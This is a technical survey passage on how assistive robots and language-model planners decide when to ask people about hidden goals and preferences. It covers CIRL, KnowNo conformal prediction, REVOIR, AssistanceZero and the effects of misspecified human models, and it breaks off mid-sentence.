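Suppose a person with a full tray is going to either the kitchen or the study, and the robot thinks both are equally likely. The robot has time to open one door. It gets a reward of 10 for opening the right door and 0 for the wrong one, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. The robot can also ask where the person is going. Asking takes no time and always gets a correct answer, but it subtracts *c* from the robot's total reward (this *c* is unrelated to the carpet).

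The kitchen is on the left and the study is on the right. Because furniture is in the way, the person's next step is towards their goal only 80% of the time. If they step left, the probability that their goal is the kitchen rises from 50% to 80%.

| What the robot does | Value | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a door now | 0.5 × 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Asks now, then opens the right door | 10 − *c* | 9 | 6 |
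| Watches one step, then opens the likelier door | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Watches one step, then asks | 0.9 × (10 − *c*) | 8.1 | 5.4 |

The robot should ask if *c* is below 2.8 and watch if it is above. A robot that compared asking only with opening a door immediately would ask whenever *c* was below 5. If *c* were between 2.8 and 5, it would interrupt the person when watching would have been better.

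The switching point depends on how much the next step reveals. If the person were equally likely to step either way regardless of their goal, watching would only waste time, and the robot should ask whenever the cost of asking is below 5.

### When the person plans too

A hidden-goal MDP treats the person's behaviour as fixed. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proposed in 2016, the person also takes into account that the robot is trying to learn their goal. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the game as

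$$\langle X,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,r\},\gamma\rangle.$$

$X$ is the set of visible states, $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, $T$ gives the transition probabilities, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The reward function $r$ depends on a parameter from the set $\Theta$, such as the goal, that only the human knows. A solution is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, that together maximize the expected reward. Researchers now often call both CIRL and hidden-goal MDPs assistance games.

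In the door example, the person could always step towards their goal, even if that meant squeezing past a chair. Watching one step would then be worth 9 instead of 7.2, so the person should do this if the average loss from the extra effort is less than 1.8. The robot should then ask only if *c* is below 1, because the person's first step already reveals their goal.

This works only if the robot knows that the person is trying to help it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's belief update depends on the person's whole policy as well as on the action the robot sees. For example, the same step to the left makes the kitchen 80% likely to be the goal if the person is walking normally, and certain to be the goal if the person is signalling.

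### Why exact planning takes so long

In an ordinary MDP, the robot needs one decision for each state. When the goal is hidden, the best decision also depends on the robot's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible goal. A single number describes the belief when there are two goals. With ten goals, there are about 4.3 trillion possible beliefs, even if the robot rounds every probability to a whole percentage.

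Exact methods avoid rounding by comparing conditional plans, which specify a response to everything the person might do. If the robot and the person each have three possible actions, there are 1,594,323 three-step conditional plans and about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ four-step ones.

Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best plan in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even if the outcome of every action is certain. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, which computer scientists generally believe are harder than NP-complete problems. But the proof uses unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, whereas the first few actions reveal a lot in many everyday tasks.

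Fern and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. The robot solves a separate MDP for each goal, as if it knew that goal, and then averages the results:

$$H(s,a)=\sum_g P(g)\,Q_g(s,a),$$

where $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ if the goal is $g$. This takes one planning problem per goal, but it assumes that the robot will know the goal after its next action. In the door example, the shortcut values watching at 9 instead of 7.2. The robot would therefore ask only if *c* was below 1, and it would miss useful questions that cost between 1 and 2.8.

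In a test of the approach, 12 students played a game in which they walked through a grid to fetch an object. Every square had four doors, and the assistant could open one before each move. One version of the shortcut reduced the number of actions by 55% and took 0.056 seconds per decision. A simpler version reduced it by 51% and took 0.002 seconds. Opening doors at random would have reduced it by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have reduced it by 78%.

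In simulations based on the students' behaviour, the search that looked furthest ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.61 seconds instead of 0.031. The assistant could not ask questions in any of these tests. Fern and colleagues think the framework could handle questions with a small amount of look-ahead, but they didn't test this.

They also show that a robot can sometimes learn quickly without asking. Suppose it makes one suggestion before each of the person's actions, the person accepts every useful suggestion, and a useless one does no harm. If the robot always suggests the action that suits the most remaining goals, each rejection rules out at least half of them. With 1,000 possible goals, the person would reject at most nine suggestions. Here a rejected suggestion narrows down the goals as a question would, and leaves the person no worse off than if the robot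 had done nothing.

### The modified Bellman update

CIRL has an additional cost because the program must plan for the person as well as the robot. The standard method turns the game into a POMDP in which each action has two parts. One is the robot's action, and the other is a decision rule that says what the person would do for every possible goal. The number of combined actions is

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|.$$

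With three actions for each player and six goals, that makes 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187.

Malik and colleagues remove the decision rules. Since the person knows the goal, the program can work out their best action for each goal separately, as long as it knows how the robot would respond. A conditional plan $\sigma$ contains exactly this information. It consists of the robot's next action $a^R$ and a further plan $v(a^H)$ for each action the person might take. The value of the plan in state $s$, which now includes the goal, is

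$$\alpha_\sigma(s)=R(s)+\gamma\max_{a^H}\sum_{s'}T(s,a^H,a^R,s')\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

The Bellman update is the standard way to calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. The modified version takes the maximum over $a^H$, which picks the person's best action directly. The program then considers only three actions instead of 2,187, and Malik and colleagues prove that it still finds the best pair of policies. If the person makes mistakes, the program can replace the maximum with an average over their likely actions, using, for example, the logit answer model.

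They tested the update on a cooking game in which a person and a robot prepare a meal together. At each step, both add one ingredient or do nothing, and only the person knows the recipe. These are the times with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Combined actions in the standard method | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
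| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The modified update was about 63 times as fast with two recipes and about 3,500 times as fast with three. With three ingredients, the standard update did not finish within two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

Despite these large savings, the robot still has to choose among conditional plans, whose number grows quickly with the number of ingredients. For larger games, Malik and colleagues combined the update with random sampling, which let them handle one game with about 10¹⁰ states. In a game with four recipes and four ingredients, 30,000 samples led to an average reward of 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.43 for the unmodified sampling method. The results varied widely between runs.

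The solutions also show how a person could tell the robot what they want without being asked. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. If they want soup, they start with tomatoes. If they want a sandwich, they do nothing on the first turn, even though they could add bread. The robot can then infer that they want a sandwich, because they would have added tomatoes if they wanted soup. With this strategy, the pair always made the right meal. When the person acted as if alone and the robot assumed this, the pair failed up to half the time.

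It isn't clear that people would think to stand still to signal "sandwich". Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs of deliberate signalling in a pilot study they describe as very preliminary.

### Asking in the middle of a task

*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) lets the robot ask questions while it works. In one example, a self-driving car is stuck behind a slower car and can't move left. It could slow down or overtake on the right, but it doesn't know how aggressively its passenger wants it to drive, so it asks which option the passenger prefers.

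Before the task, the robot learns how valuable each action is under many possible sets of preferences. During the task, it keeps a probability for each set and updates these probabilities after every answer, using the logit answer model. At each step, it calculates the expected value of information for pairs of actions and asks about the pair with the highest value if that value exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it continues the task.

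This takes little computing during the drive. The simulated car has five actions, so there are ten pairs to compare, and the program had already learned the action values for 100 sets of preferences. The robot only has to reweight these values for each possible answer, without making new plans.

The paper's printed formula for this value appears to be wrong. It picks the best action separately for each set of preferences before averaging, as if the robot already knew the preferences. By that formula, every question is worth 0, and a robot with a positive threshold would never ask. The robots in the experiments did ask, so their program presumably averaged the action values before picking the best action.

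In a user study, 22 people answered questions from a simulated car over five drives with each of three methods. Two of the methods were included for comparison: one asked when the car was uncertain about the value of its best action, and the other asked at random.

| Result | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 8.24 | 10.33 | 8.81 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 8.51 | 1.03 |
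| Difference from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (out of 7) | 5.32 | 4.00 | 4.23 |

Myers and colleagues don't say whether the question counts are for one drive or all five. They had also tuned the methods in simulation to ask similar numbers of questions, so the small difference between 8.24 and 8.81 isn't very informative. The stronger result is that well-timed questions led to better driving than about the same number of random ones. The uncertainty method did badly, partly because it kept asking the same question at consecutive steps.

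They report no success rates for the task. Their charts show that their method scored higher than the others in simulated driving and block-pushing, with fewer questions. A real Fetch robot also pushed a cup to its goal, but a program answered the questions, and the robot started from positions where the method had already succeeded in simulation.

The method shares the weakness of Fern and colleagues' shortcut, because it averages values that assume the robot will know the person's preferences from the next step on. Suppose the robot in the door example can learn only from answers and has a threshold of 2. It values waiting at 9 and asking at 10, so the question seems to be worth only 1, which is below the threshold. The robot waits, faces the same choice at the next step, and waits again. Myers and colleagues argue that this overconfidence may not matter much, because the robot can ask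 later when the choice becomes important. That seems reasonable on a road, where the situation keeps changing, but in the door example the robot would never ask or open a door.

The method also assumes that the person answers immediately. A passenger may need longer to decide than the car has before it must brake.

### Replacing exact planning with search and learned predictions

All the games above have a short list of goals or preferences. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each of the 1,100 positions in the building area can be empty or contain one of nine types of block. The assistant has over 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment.

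AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the block type at each position, because no program could store a probability for every possible house. The prediction takes about 11,000 numbers. The same network also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how well the rest of the game will go.

The program uses these predictions in a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. For each simulated step, it does the following:

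1. It picks an action for the assistant.
2. It draws an action for the person from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the houses the network considers likely.

The network then learns from the results of the search and from the real houses, which the program can see during training.

Training also requires a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and trained a network to imitate them. Small errors accumulated, so after ten minutes this model had built 41% of the house on average, compared with 80% for real people. Adding a tree search that favours useful actions raised the figure to 75%. Models that tried to build as efficiently as possible worked much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly.

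The assistant trained for 500 rounds, each running 256 copies of the game for 64 steps. That makes about 8.2 million steps and, at 100 simulations per step, about 819 million simulations. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how many hours this took. Once trained, the assistant can run in real time on an ordinary graphics card. It did just as well without the search, using only the network's suggestions, so nearly all the planning can happen before the assistant meets the person.

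With the best simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's block placements and removals from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3%. In a separate comparison, an assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built at most 7%, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero.

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated it 3.1 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an experienced human player. This is good evidence that an assistant trained on a simulated person can help real people, at least in a task where the goal is always a house.

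The assistant never asks a question, because the game has no action for asking. Instead, it builds what it predicts the person wants and learns from corrections. If it makes the walls too high and the person removes one block, the assistant removes the other extra blocks. In effect, it asks by acting, which suits Minecraft because the person can undo a wrong block in one move. A household robot can't learn this way whether it may cross the carpet with dirty wheels, because the correction would come after the carpet was dirty.

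AssistanceZero also has no guarantee that its policy is close to the best possible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes finding learning algorithms with such a guarantee as a problem still open after the work of Malik and Laidlaw and their colleagues. It proposes a learning method for a subclass called communication games. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in a similar game, where a clarifying question would be one possible message, but they haven't yet tested this.

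## Using a language model as a stand-in for the person

AssistanceZero learned with a simulated person, which its designers had to build from recordings of people playing the game. A pretrained language model is a ready-made alternative. It has learned from a lot of text, much of it about what people do and like, so it can guess that someone who orders an omelette probably wants it for breakfast and on a plate. When such guesses are right, the robot needs to ask fewer questions.

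Robot planners use these guesses in three ways. The first is to propose likely preferences. In *APRICOT* (2024), a language model lists several preferences that would explain how someone arranged food in a fridge.

The second use is to write candidate questions. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) describes a robot that must work out which of several similar objects a person means. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, lists features such as colour and shape. The program picks the feature with the highest information gain, and the model turns it into a short question. The robot identified the right object 88.5% of the time in a test of 120 scenes.

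The third is to predict the person's answer. *APRICOT* uses a separate prompt to have the language model answer a question as someone with a given preference would. This makes the language model the answer model, in place of a formula such as the logit.

A designer could also leave all the questioning to the language model, but the number of questions then depends on which model is used. In the tests by Sikes and Sreedharan described earlier, Mistral asked an average of six questions, Qwen four and Gemma two. The systems below therefore add a rule for when to ask.

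### KnowNo and conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method of this kind, called KnowNo. Suppose someone in an office kitchen with two drawers tells a robot to put the Coke in the drawer. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". In a second prompt, the program asks the model which option is correct, and it uses the probability the model gives each letter from A to E as the robot's confidence in that option.

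These confidences may be far too high or too low. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps a set of options large enough to include the correct one with a chosen probability. It requires $N$ calibration examples for which the correct step is known. Each example gets a score $\kappa_i$, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct step. If the robot may fail in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tasks, the cut-off $\hat q$ is the score in position

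$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$$

when the program sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The robot keeps every step with a confidence of at least $1-\hat q$. If only one step remains, it carries out that step. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

For example, suppose nine calibration examples have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For the Coke, the model assigns 48% to the top drawer, 35% to the middle drawer and 17% to an unlisted option.

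| Target success rate | Cut-off | Lowest confidence kept | Steps kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7th score, 0.55 | 45% | Top drawer | Uses the top drawer |
| 80% | 8th score, 0.70 | 30% | Top drawer, middle drawer | Asks |
| 90% | 9th score, 0.90 | 10% | All three | Asks |

This works because a new example's score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among the nine old scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth lowest.

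A calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance. Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and tighten the cut-off until they are 99% sure of reaching the target. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating for about 89%.

### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that the robot will complete at least the chosen share of tasks. The guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same source as the calibration examples, the person always answers correctly, the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, and the robot can carry out the steps. For tasks with several steps, the program scores each calibration example by the correct step with the lowest confidence, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

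The robot reaches its target even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, but a poor model leads to larger sets and more questions.

However, the guarantee is an average over everyone in the calibration set. Suppose 90% of office workers want the Coke in the top drawer, the model's confidences match these shares, and the target is 80%. The robot keeps the top drawer as its only option and asks nobody. It exceeds its target, but always puts the Coke in the wrong drawer for the other 10% of workers.

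To protect a particular person, the robot would need calibration examples from that person. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect them in the home. Labelling their 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones, so the person would have to answer many questions before the method began to reduce the number they were asked.

### How often KnowNo asked

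The amount of help depended on how vague the instructions were. In a simulation with a target of 85%, the robot asked in 18% of tasks when people used unusual words for objects, 69% when they were vague about positions and 79% when they were vague about numbers. Ren and colleagues also tested two real robots:

| Task | Target | Correct plans with KnowNo | Correct plans without help | How often the robot asked |
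|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food by a person's tastes | 75% | 76% | 41% | 58% of steps |
| Fetching and putting away things in a kitchen | 85% | 87% | 62% | 67% of tasks |

A simpler method, which adds options until their confidences reach a fixed total, needed more help to produce the same share of correct plans. With this method, the robot asked for help at 72% of steps in the first task and in 81% of the kitchen tasks.

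Both methods use a language model, so comparing them doesn't show how many questions the model itself saves. The food task allows a rough estimate. Each trial had three items and KnowNo asked at 58% of steps, so it asked roughly 1.7 questions per trial. A robot without a language model could have asked about all three items. KnowNo therefore saved about 1.3 questions per trial, but 24% of its plans were wrong. Correct answers about all three items would have settled where each one belonged.

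KnowNo needs little computing compared with the planners in earlier sections. It makes two model calls per step, sometimes a third to word the question, and doesn't plan for possible answers. Ren and colleagues report computing time only as a ratio. An alternative that repeated the prompt with 20 different sets of examples took 20 times as long as KnowNo.

The language models in these tests are now several generations old, but *CoFineLLM* (2025) still warns that the help rate can become prohibitively high, because developers train language models without considering the sets that conformal prediction will build from their outputs. It includes conformal prediction in the training, which makes the sets smaller and reduces the number of questions while keeping the guarantee.

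### Deciding whether a question is worth asking

KnowNo asks whenever more than one step remains, even if the choice hardly matters to the person. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, instead estimate how much the answer would improve the plan. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model for all three purposes:

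1. The model proposes preferences the person may have and rates how well they fit the conversation so far.
2. It writes several candidate questions and simulates how people with different preferences would answer them.
3. It plans for the simulated answers and judges how well each plan would suit the person.
4. The robot asks the best question if the expected improvement is greater than the cost of asking. Otherwise, it acts.

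The expected improvement in the last step is the expected value of information.

The household test used a text-based simulation with over 230 objects. The robot had to prepare meals for simulated people with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The best version of REVOIR keeps a separate probability $p_m$ for each possible preference and scores a plan by

$$\frac{\sum_{m\ \text{satisfied}} p_m}{\sum_{m\ \text{satisfied or violated}} p_m}.$$

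If the robot assigns a 60% probability to the person preferring oat milk and 40% to cow's milk, a plan with oat milk has an expected score of 0.6. If the robot asks first, it can choose the right milk and score 1. The question is therefore worth 0.4, far more than the test's 0.0005 penalty for asking it.

The table shows the results for simulated people who were not among the examples available to the methods.

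| Method | Questions | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 28.6% |
| ReAct (the model reasons in words and decides for itself when to ask) | 2.4 | 36.8% |
| Reflection-DPO (a model trained to ask) | 9.5 | 42.9% |
| Always asks | 22.4 | 50.8% |
| REVOIR without examples of other people | 2.2 | 49.5% |
| REVOIR with examples of other people | 2.0 | 56.0% |
| Knows all the preferences | 0 | 65.5% |

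REVOIR satisfied more preferences with two questions than the model trained to ask did with nine or ten. But the rule for choosing questions can't be the only reason. Another version of REVOIR judged complete lists of preferences instead of keeping a probability for each one. Without examples of other people, that version asked a similar number of questions but satisfied only 33 to 36% of preferences, no more than ReAct. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping a probability for each preference.

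Every method in the table uses a language model, so the results don't show how many questions the model saves. The household results give question counts but no computing times. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do report computation for a separate test, in which an assistant answered ambiguous factual questions. They measure it in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads or writes. The program considered five questions and five possible meanings at a time, which required 25 simulated answers. With a small model, REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500 tokens, four to eight times as many as ReAct.

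In that test, the simulated person could sometimes correct a wrong answer. With the tightest limit on message length, REVOIR asked 1.0 question on average instead of 1.9, but the person also had to make 1.25 corrections, so the total of questions and corrections rose slightly. With looser limits, the total fell. Like AssistanceZero, this approach suits tasks in which mistakes are easy to undo.

### Letting a model compare motions

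A vision-language model can also answer the robot's questions in the person's place. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) use such a model to compare pairs of robot motions, and ask a person only about the pairs where the model is uncertain. In simulated manipulation tasks, their robots matched or outperformed those trained with leading methods, using as few as half as many human answers.

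These model calls take time too. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that each call uses substantial resources and that models often don't choose when two motions look alike. The SPEAR method therefore selects pairs that the model should be able to tell apart. It succeeded in 88.9% of attempts on average, 23.3 percentage points more than the methods it was compared with, and reduced training time on tasks involving contact with objects. *DAPPER* (2025) reports that vision-language models also tend to be overconfident when they choose.

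In tasks like these, most people would agree on what counts as success. The results are therefore evidence that a model can recognise progress, but they provide little evidence about whether it can predict how a particular person wants the task done.

For matters of taste, the model can suggest options for the person to judge. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (2025), a language model proposes several ways for a four-legged robot to move, and the person ranks them. Ranking five motions provides ten pairwise comparisons. The program creates many more by assuming that the person would prefer any short segment of a higher-ranked motion to any segment of a lower-ranked one. This assumption could teach the robot the wrong preferences if the person liked a motion only for how it ended.

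### Can a model guess one person's preferences?

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) compared guessing a person's preferences with asking about them. In each test case, several actions would fulfil a request, but only one matched the person's preferences. The paper's system, CLIPR, first gives a language model some example requests without the preferred actions. The model looks for differences between the options that might matter, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks the person about them. It stops when it judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit, and then turns the answers into rules such as "Always serve drinks cold."

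The table shows how often the preferred action was chosen, averaged over several language models.

| Dataset | Guess from the request alone | Guess after seeing example requests | CLIPR, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiK | 50.3% | 54.9% | 83.3% |
| Housekeep | 28.0% | 27.8% | 47.8% |
| Mobile M. | 30.8% | 29.7% | 67.1% |

Seeing more requests hardly improved the model's guesses, but answers from the person improved them a lot. On Housekeep, the model still chose wrongly more than half the time after asking. These answers came from simulated users, but in a study with 30 people, CLIPR also did better than the methods it was compared with.

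The other tests support the same conclusion. In the household simulation, a model that asked no questions satisfied less than half as many preferences as one that had access to all of them. Without help, the robot in KnowNo's food task sorted all three items correctly in 41% of plans. If every item was equally difficult, it was right about each one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The simulated person in this task mostly liked healthy food and disliked sweets, a fairly easy pattern to guess.

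A language model can still mispredict a person's answer when the person's preferences are known, although the task should be easier. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the language model that played the user in their factual test with nine people. The people read what the user had meant and said whether the assistant's reply would have satisfied them. The model agreed with them in 72 of 89 cases, but they were satisfied in 74, so a program that always predicted satisfaction would have done slightly better. The people agreed with only 8 of the model's 18 rejections.

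### What a wrong guess does to the number of questions

KnowNo asks more questions when the language model's guesses are worse, as long as the calibration examples reveal the problem. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content, the help rate in the kitchen task rose from 67% to 86%, while the share of correct plans stayed at 87%.

Without such calibration, a confident wrong guess can instead lead to too few questions. REVOIR stops asking when it predicts from simulated answers that another question wouldn't help. This must be why it usually stopped after two questions in the household test, where asking carried almost no penalty. If the model never generates a preference, it can't simulate an answer that reveals it. More reasoning doesn't necessarily help either. In the factual test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models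 using ReAct asked very little at the higher reasoning settings, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer.

CLIPR looks for errors after the robot has acted. The person accepts or rejects each decision, and the program considers asking another question when accuracy falls unusually far below its past average. With an average of 80%, a standard deviation of 5 points and an allowed drop of one standard deviation, the threshold is 75%. The program adopts a new rule only if accuracy on earlier decisions doesn't fall. Hyk and Saisubramanian report that CLIPR can recover from corrupted rules and makes up to 96% fewer model calls than methods that learn from continual feedback.

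That figure measures computing in calls, not seconds, and it doesn't count the person's effort in judging every decision. If the rules are wrong from the start and the first review doesn't correct them, accuracy may stay low without dropping unexpectedly, so the trigger may not make the robot ask again.

A robot that learns from comparisons can gradually correct a poor first guess. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model writes an initial reward function, and the robot learns a correction to it from people's preferences. The robot learned fastest this way in manipulation tasks. In walking and running tasks, it learned more slowly than with a simple hand-written reward, probably because the language model was less accurate about how bodies move.

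## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

A model of the person can fail because a language model guesses badly, but also because the robot uses the wrong formula for how people choose or is wrong about what they believe. Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), tested how much such errors matter for a self-driving car. Their robot learns about another driver by watching instead of asking, so they measured how much data it needed rather than how many questions it asked.

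### Theory of mind against a learned predictor

On a simulated road, the robot car starts behind a car with a human driver and tries to get past. Its best move is to edge out slightly so that the driver makes room, which means it has to predict how the driver will react. Choudhury and colleagues compared three approaches:

- With a theory of mind, the robot assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of features, such as distance from other cars and progress along the road. It learns the weights from recorded driving and then works out the driver's best response to each of its own possible plans.
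- With a learned predictor, a neural network predicts the driver's actions from the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan. It makes no assumption about what the driver wants.
- Without any model of the driver, the robot learns by trial and error what to do itself.

This theory of mind combines an answer model with a belief model, because it also assumes that the driver can see the robot's plan.

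A program played the driver. When the program behaved exactly as the theory assumes, the theory led to the best driving and needed the least data. The predictor needed about 100 times as much data to come close, and that data had to come from the robot's own drives. When the predictor learned only from the recordings that the theory used, the robot never learned to pass. Trial and error needed far more data than the predictor and never caught up.

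Choudhury and colleagues then changed the driver in seven ways that break the theory's assumptions.

| Change to the driver | Result |
|---|---|
| Can't see cars in their blind spots | Theory stays ahead |
| Swerves away if the robot turns slightly towards their lane | Theory stays ahead |
| Dislikes having a car in their blind spot | Theory stays ahead |
| Can turn and accelerate only half as sharply | Both do worse, theory stays ahead |
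| Minds a car beside them more than one behind | Predictor overtakes after 900 samples |
| Plans one step ahead instead of five | Predictor overtakes after 500 samples |
| Drives slowly and stops if a car comes close behind | Predictor does much better |

When the other driver planned only one step ahead, the robot with the theory settled on changing lanes completely to get past after about 250 samples. At that point, the robot with the predictor was still hitting the other car. By 2,500 samples, the robot with the predictor had learned that it could stay partly in the lane and make the driver move. The robot with the theory had not improved, because the theory assumed a far-sighted driver and no set of weights could make that driver behave like a short-sighted one.

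The first three results are weak evidence that a theory of mind tolerates errors. The robot approached from behind and was almost never in the driver's blind spot, and both cars started in the same lane, so these changes hardly affected the test. The test in which the driver changed after training is more convincing. Models trained on the original driver then worked better with the theory than with the predictor, even for the driver who panicked. A robot that learns from one person and then works for another may therefore do better with a simple theory than with a flexible predictor.

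Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the exact tipping points apply only to this task and these invented drivers. Collecting 500 samples from real drivers would also be dangerous if the robot was still crashing.

### One mistaken answer

An answer model can cause the same kind of lasting error. If $\beta$, the consistency parameter in the logit answer model, is too high, the robot gives too much weight to the person's mistaken answers.

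Suppose *c*, the person's dislike of a dirty carpet, is equally likely to be 0 or 1.8. They prefer the carpet by 0.81 if *c* is 0, and the passage by the same amount if *c* is 1.8. The true value is 0, but the person picks the passage by mistake.

| Assumed $\beta$ | Chance of a mistake, according to the model | Belief that *c* is 1.8, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 50% to 69% | 19 points |
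| 5 | 1.7% | 50% to 98% | 48 points |

The robot that assumes more consistency moves two and a half times as far in the wrong direction. If it stops asking once it is 95% sure, it stops after this one answer. If the person's real $\beta$ is 1, it will be wrong 31% of the time. A robot with the correct $\beta$ keeps asking until one option has four more votes than the other. This takes nearly ten questions on average, and the robot is wrong about 4% of the time. The robot with the wrong model asks about nine fewer questions because it stops before it has enough evidence.

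Underestimating $\beta$ is less harmful than overestimating it. If the person's real $\beta$ is 5 but the robot assumes 1, it asks about four questions when one would have been enough. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found a similar asymmetry in simulated grids. They also prove that after a mistaken answer, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) shows that, in the worst case, a robot learning from demonstrations learns the wrong reward function if it overestimates what the person is able to do, and learns nothing if it underestimates this.

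More answers don't always correct the error. Suppose *c* can take any value, its true value is 3 and the real $\beta$ is 1, so the person picks the passage 87% of the time and the carpet 13%. If the robot assumes a $\beta$ of 5, it expects someone with that strong a dislike to almost never pick the carpet. It can explain the 13% only by a weaker dislike, so even after thousands of answers it estimates *c* at 1.32. In this house, it still takes the right route. But if the passage were three steps longer than the carpet route, as in the imagined house earlier, the robot would cross the carpet when the person would prefer the passage.

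Ghosal and colleagues also found that a wrong $\beta$ can make a robot ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, people were good at comparing motions but bad at demonstrating them. A robot that assumed the same $\beta$ for both learned less, largely because it chose the wrong requests. Comparisons also provided more information than demonstrations when people had the same low consistency at both. These results complicate the earlier advice to collect demonstrations before asking questions.

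Some human errors are systematic. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that had a correct model of a simulated person's bias with robots that assumed noisy but unbiased choices. Using the wrong model did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes unbiased choices infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one.

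### How errors spread to the inferred reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied whether a nearly correct model is good enough. In their setting, a robot watches demonstrations and picks the reward parameters $\tilde\theta$ that make them most likely under its model $\tilde\pi$. The person's true parameters are $\theta^*$, and they really behave according to $\pi^*$. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error in each state by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

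$$D_{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)=\sum_a \pi^*(a)\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)},$$

which is 0 if the model predicts every action's probability correctly. If a person crosses the carpet half the time and the model predicts 57%, the divergence is about 0.01.

In the worst case, even a nearly correct model of the person can lead the robot to infer a very wrong reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every state, but whose reward parameters differ from those the robot infers by a squared error of more than half the largest possible. This can happen even if every demonstrated action is the one the person was most likely to take.

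In a version of their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with $\theta$ near 0 prefer low numbers and people with $\theta$ near 1 prefer high ones. The robot sees the person pick 0.999 and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But this person's $\theta$ is near 0, and they are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number from a tiny interval around 0.999. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they pick from it only about six times in 10,000, so the model is almost right about their behaviour overall but wrong about the choice the robot saw.

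Real people are unlikely to have habits that match the robot's data so precisely. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition, strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards by at least some amount $\kappa$ as the reward parameters change. An action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises then can't become attractive again later. If this holds for both the person and the model, and only one set of parameters fits the person's behaviour best, then

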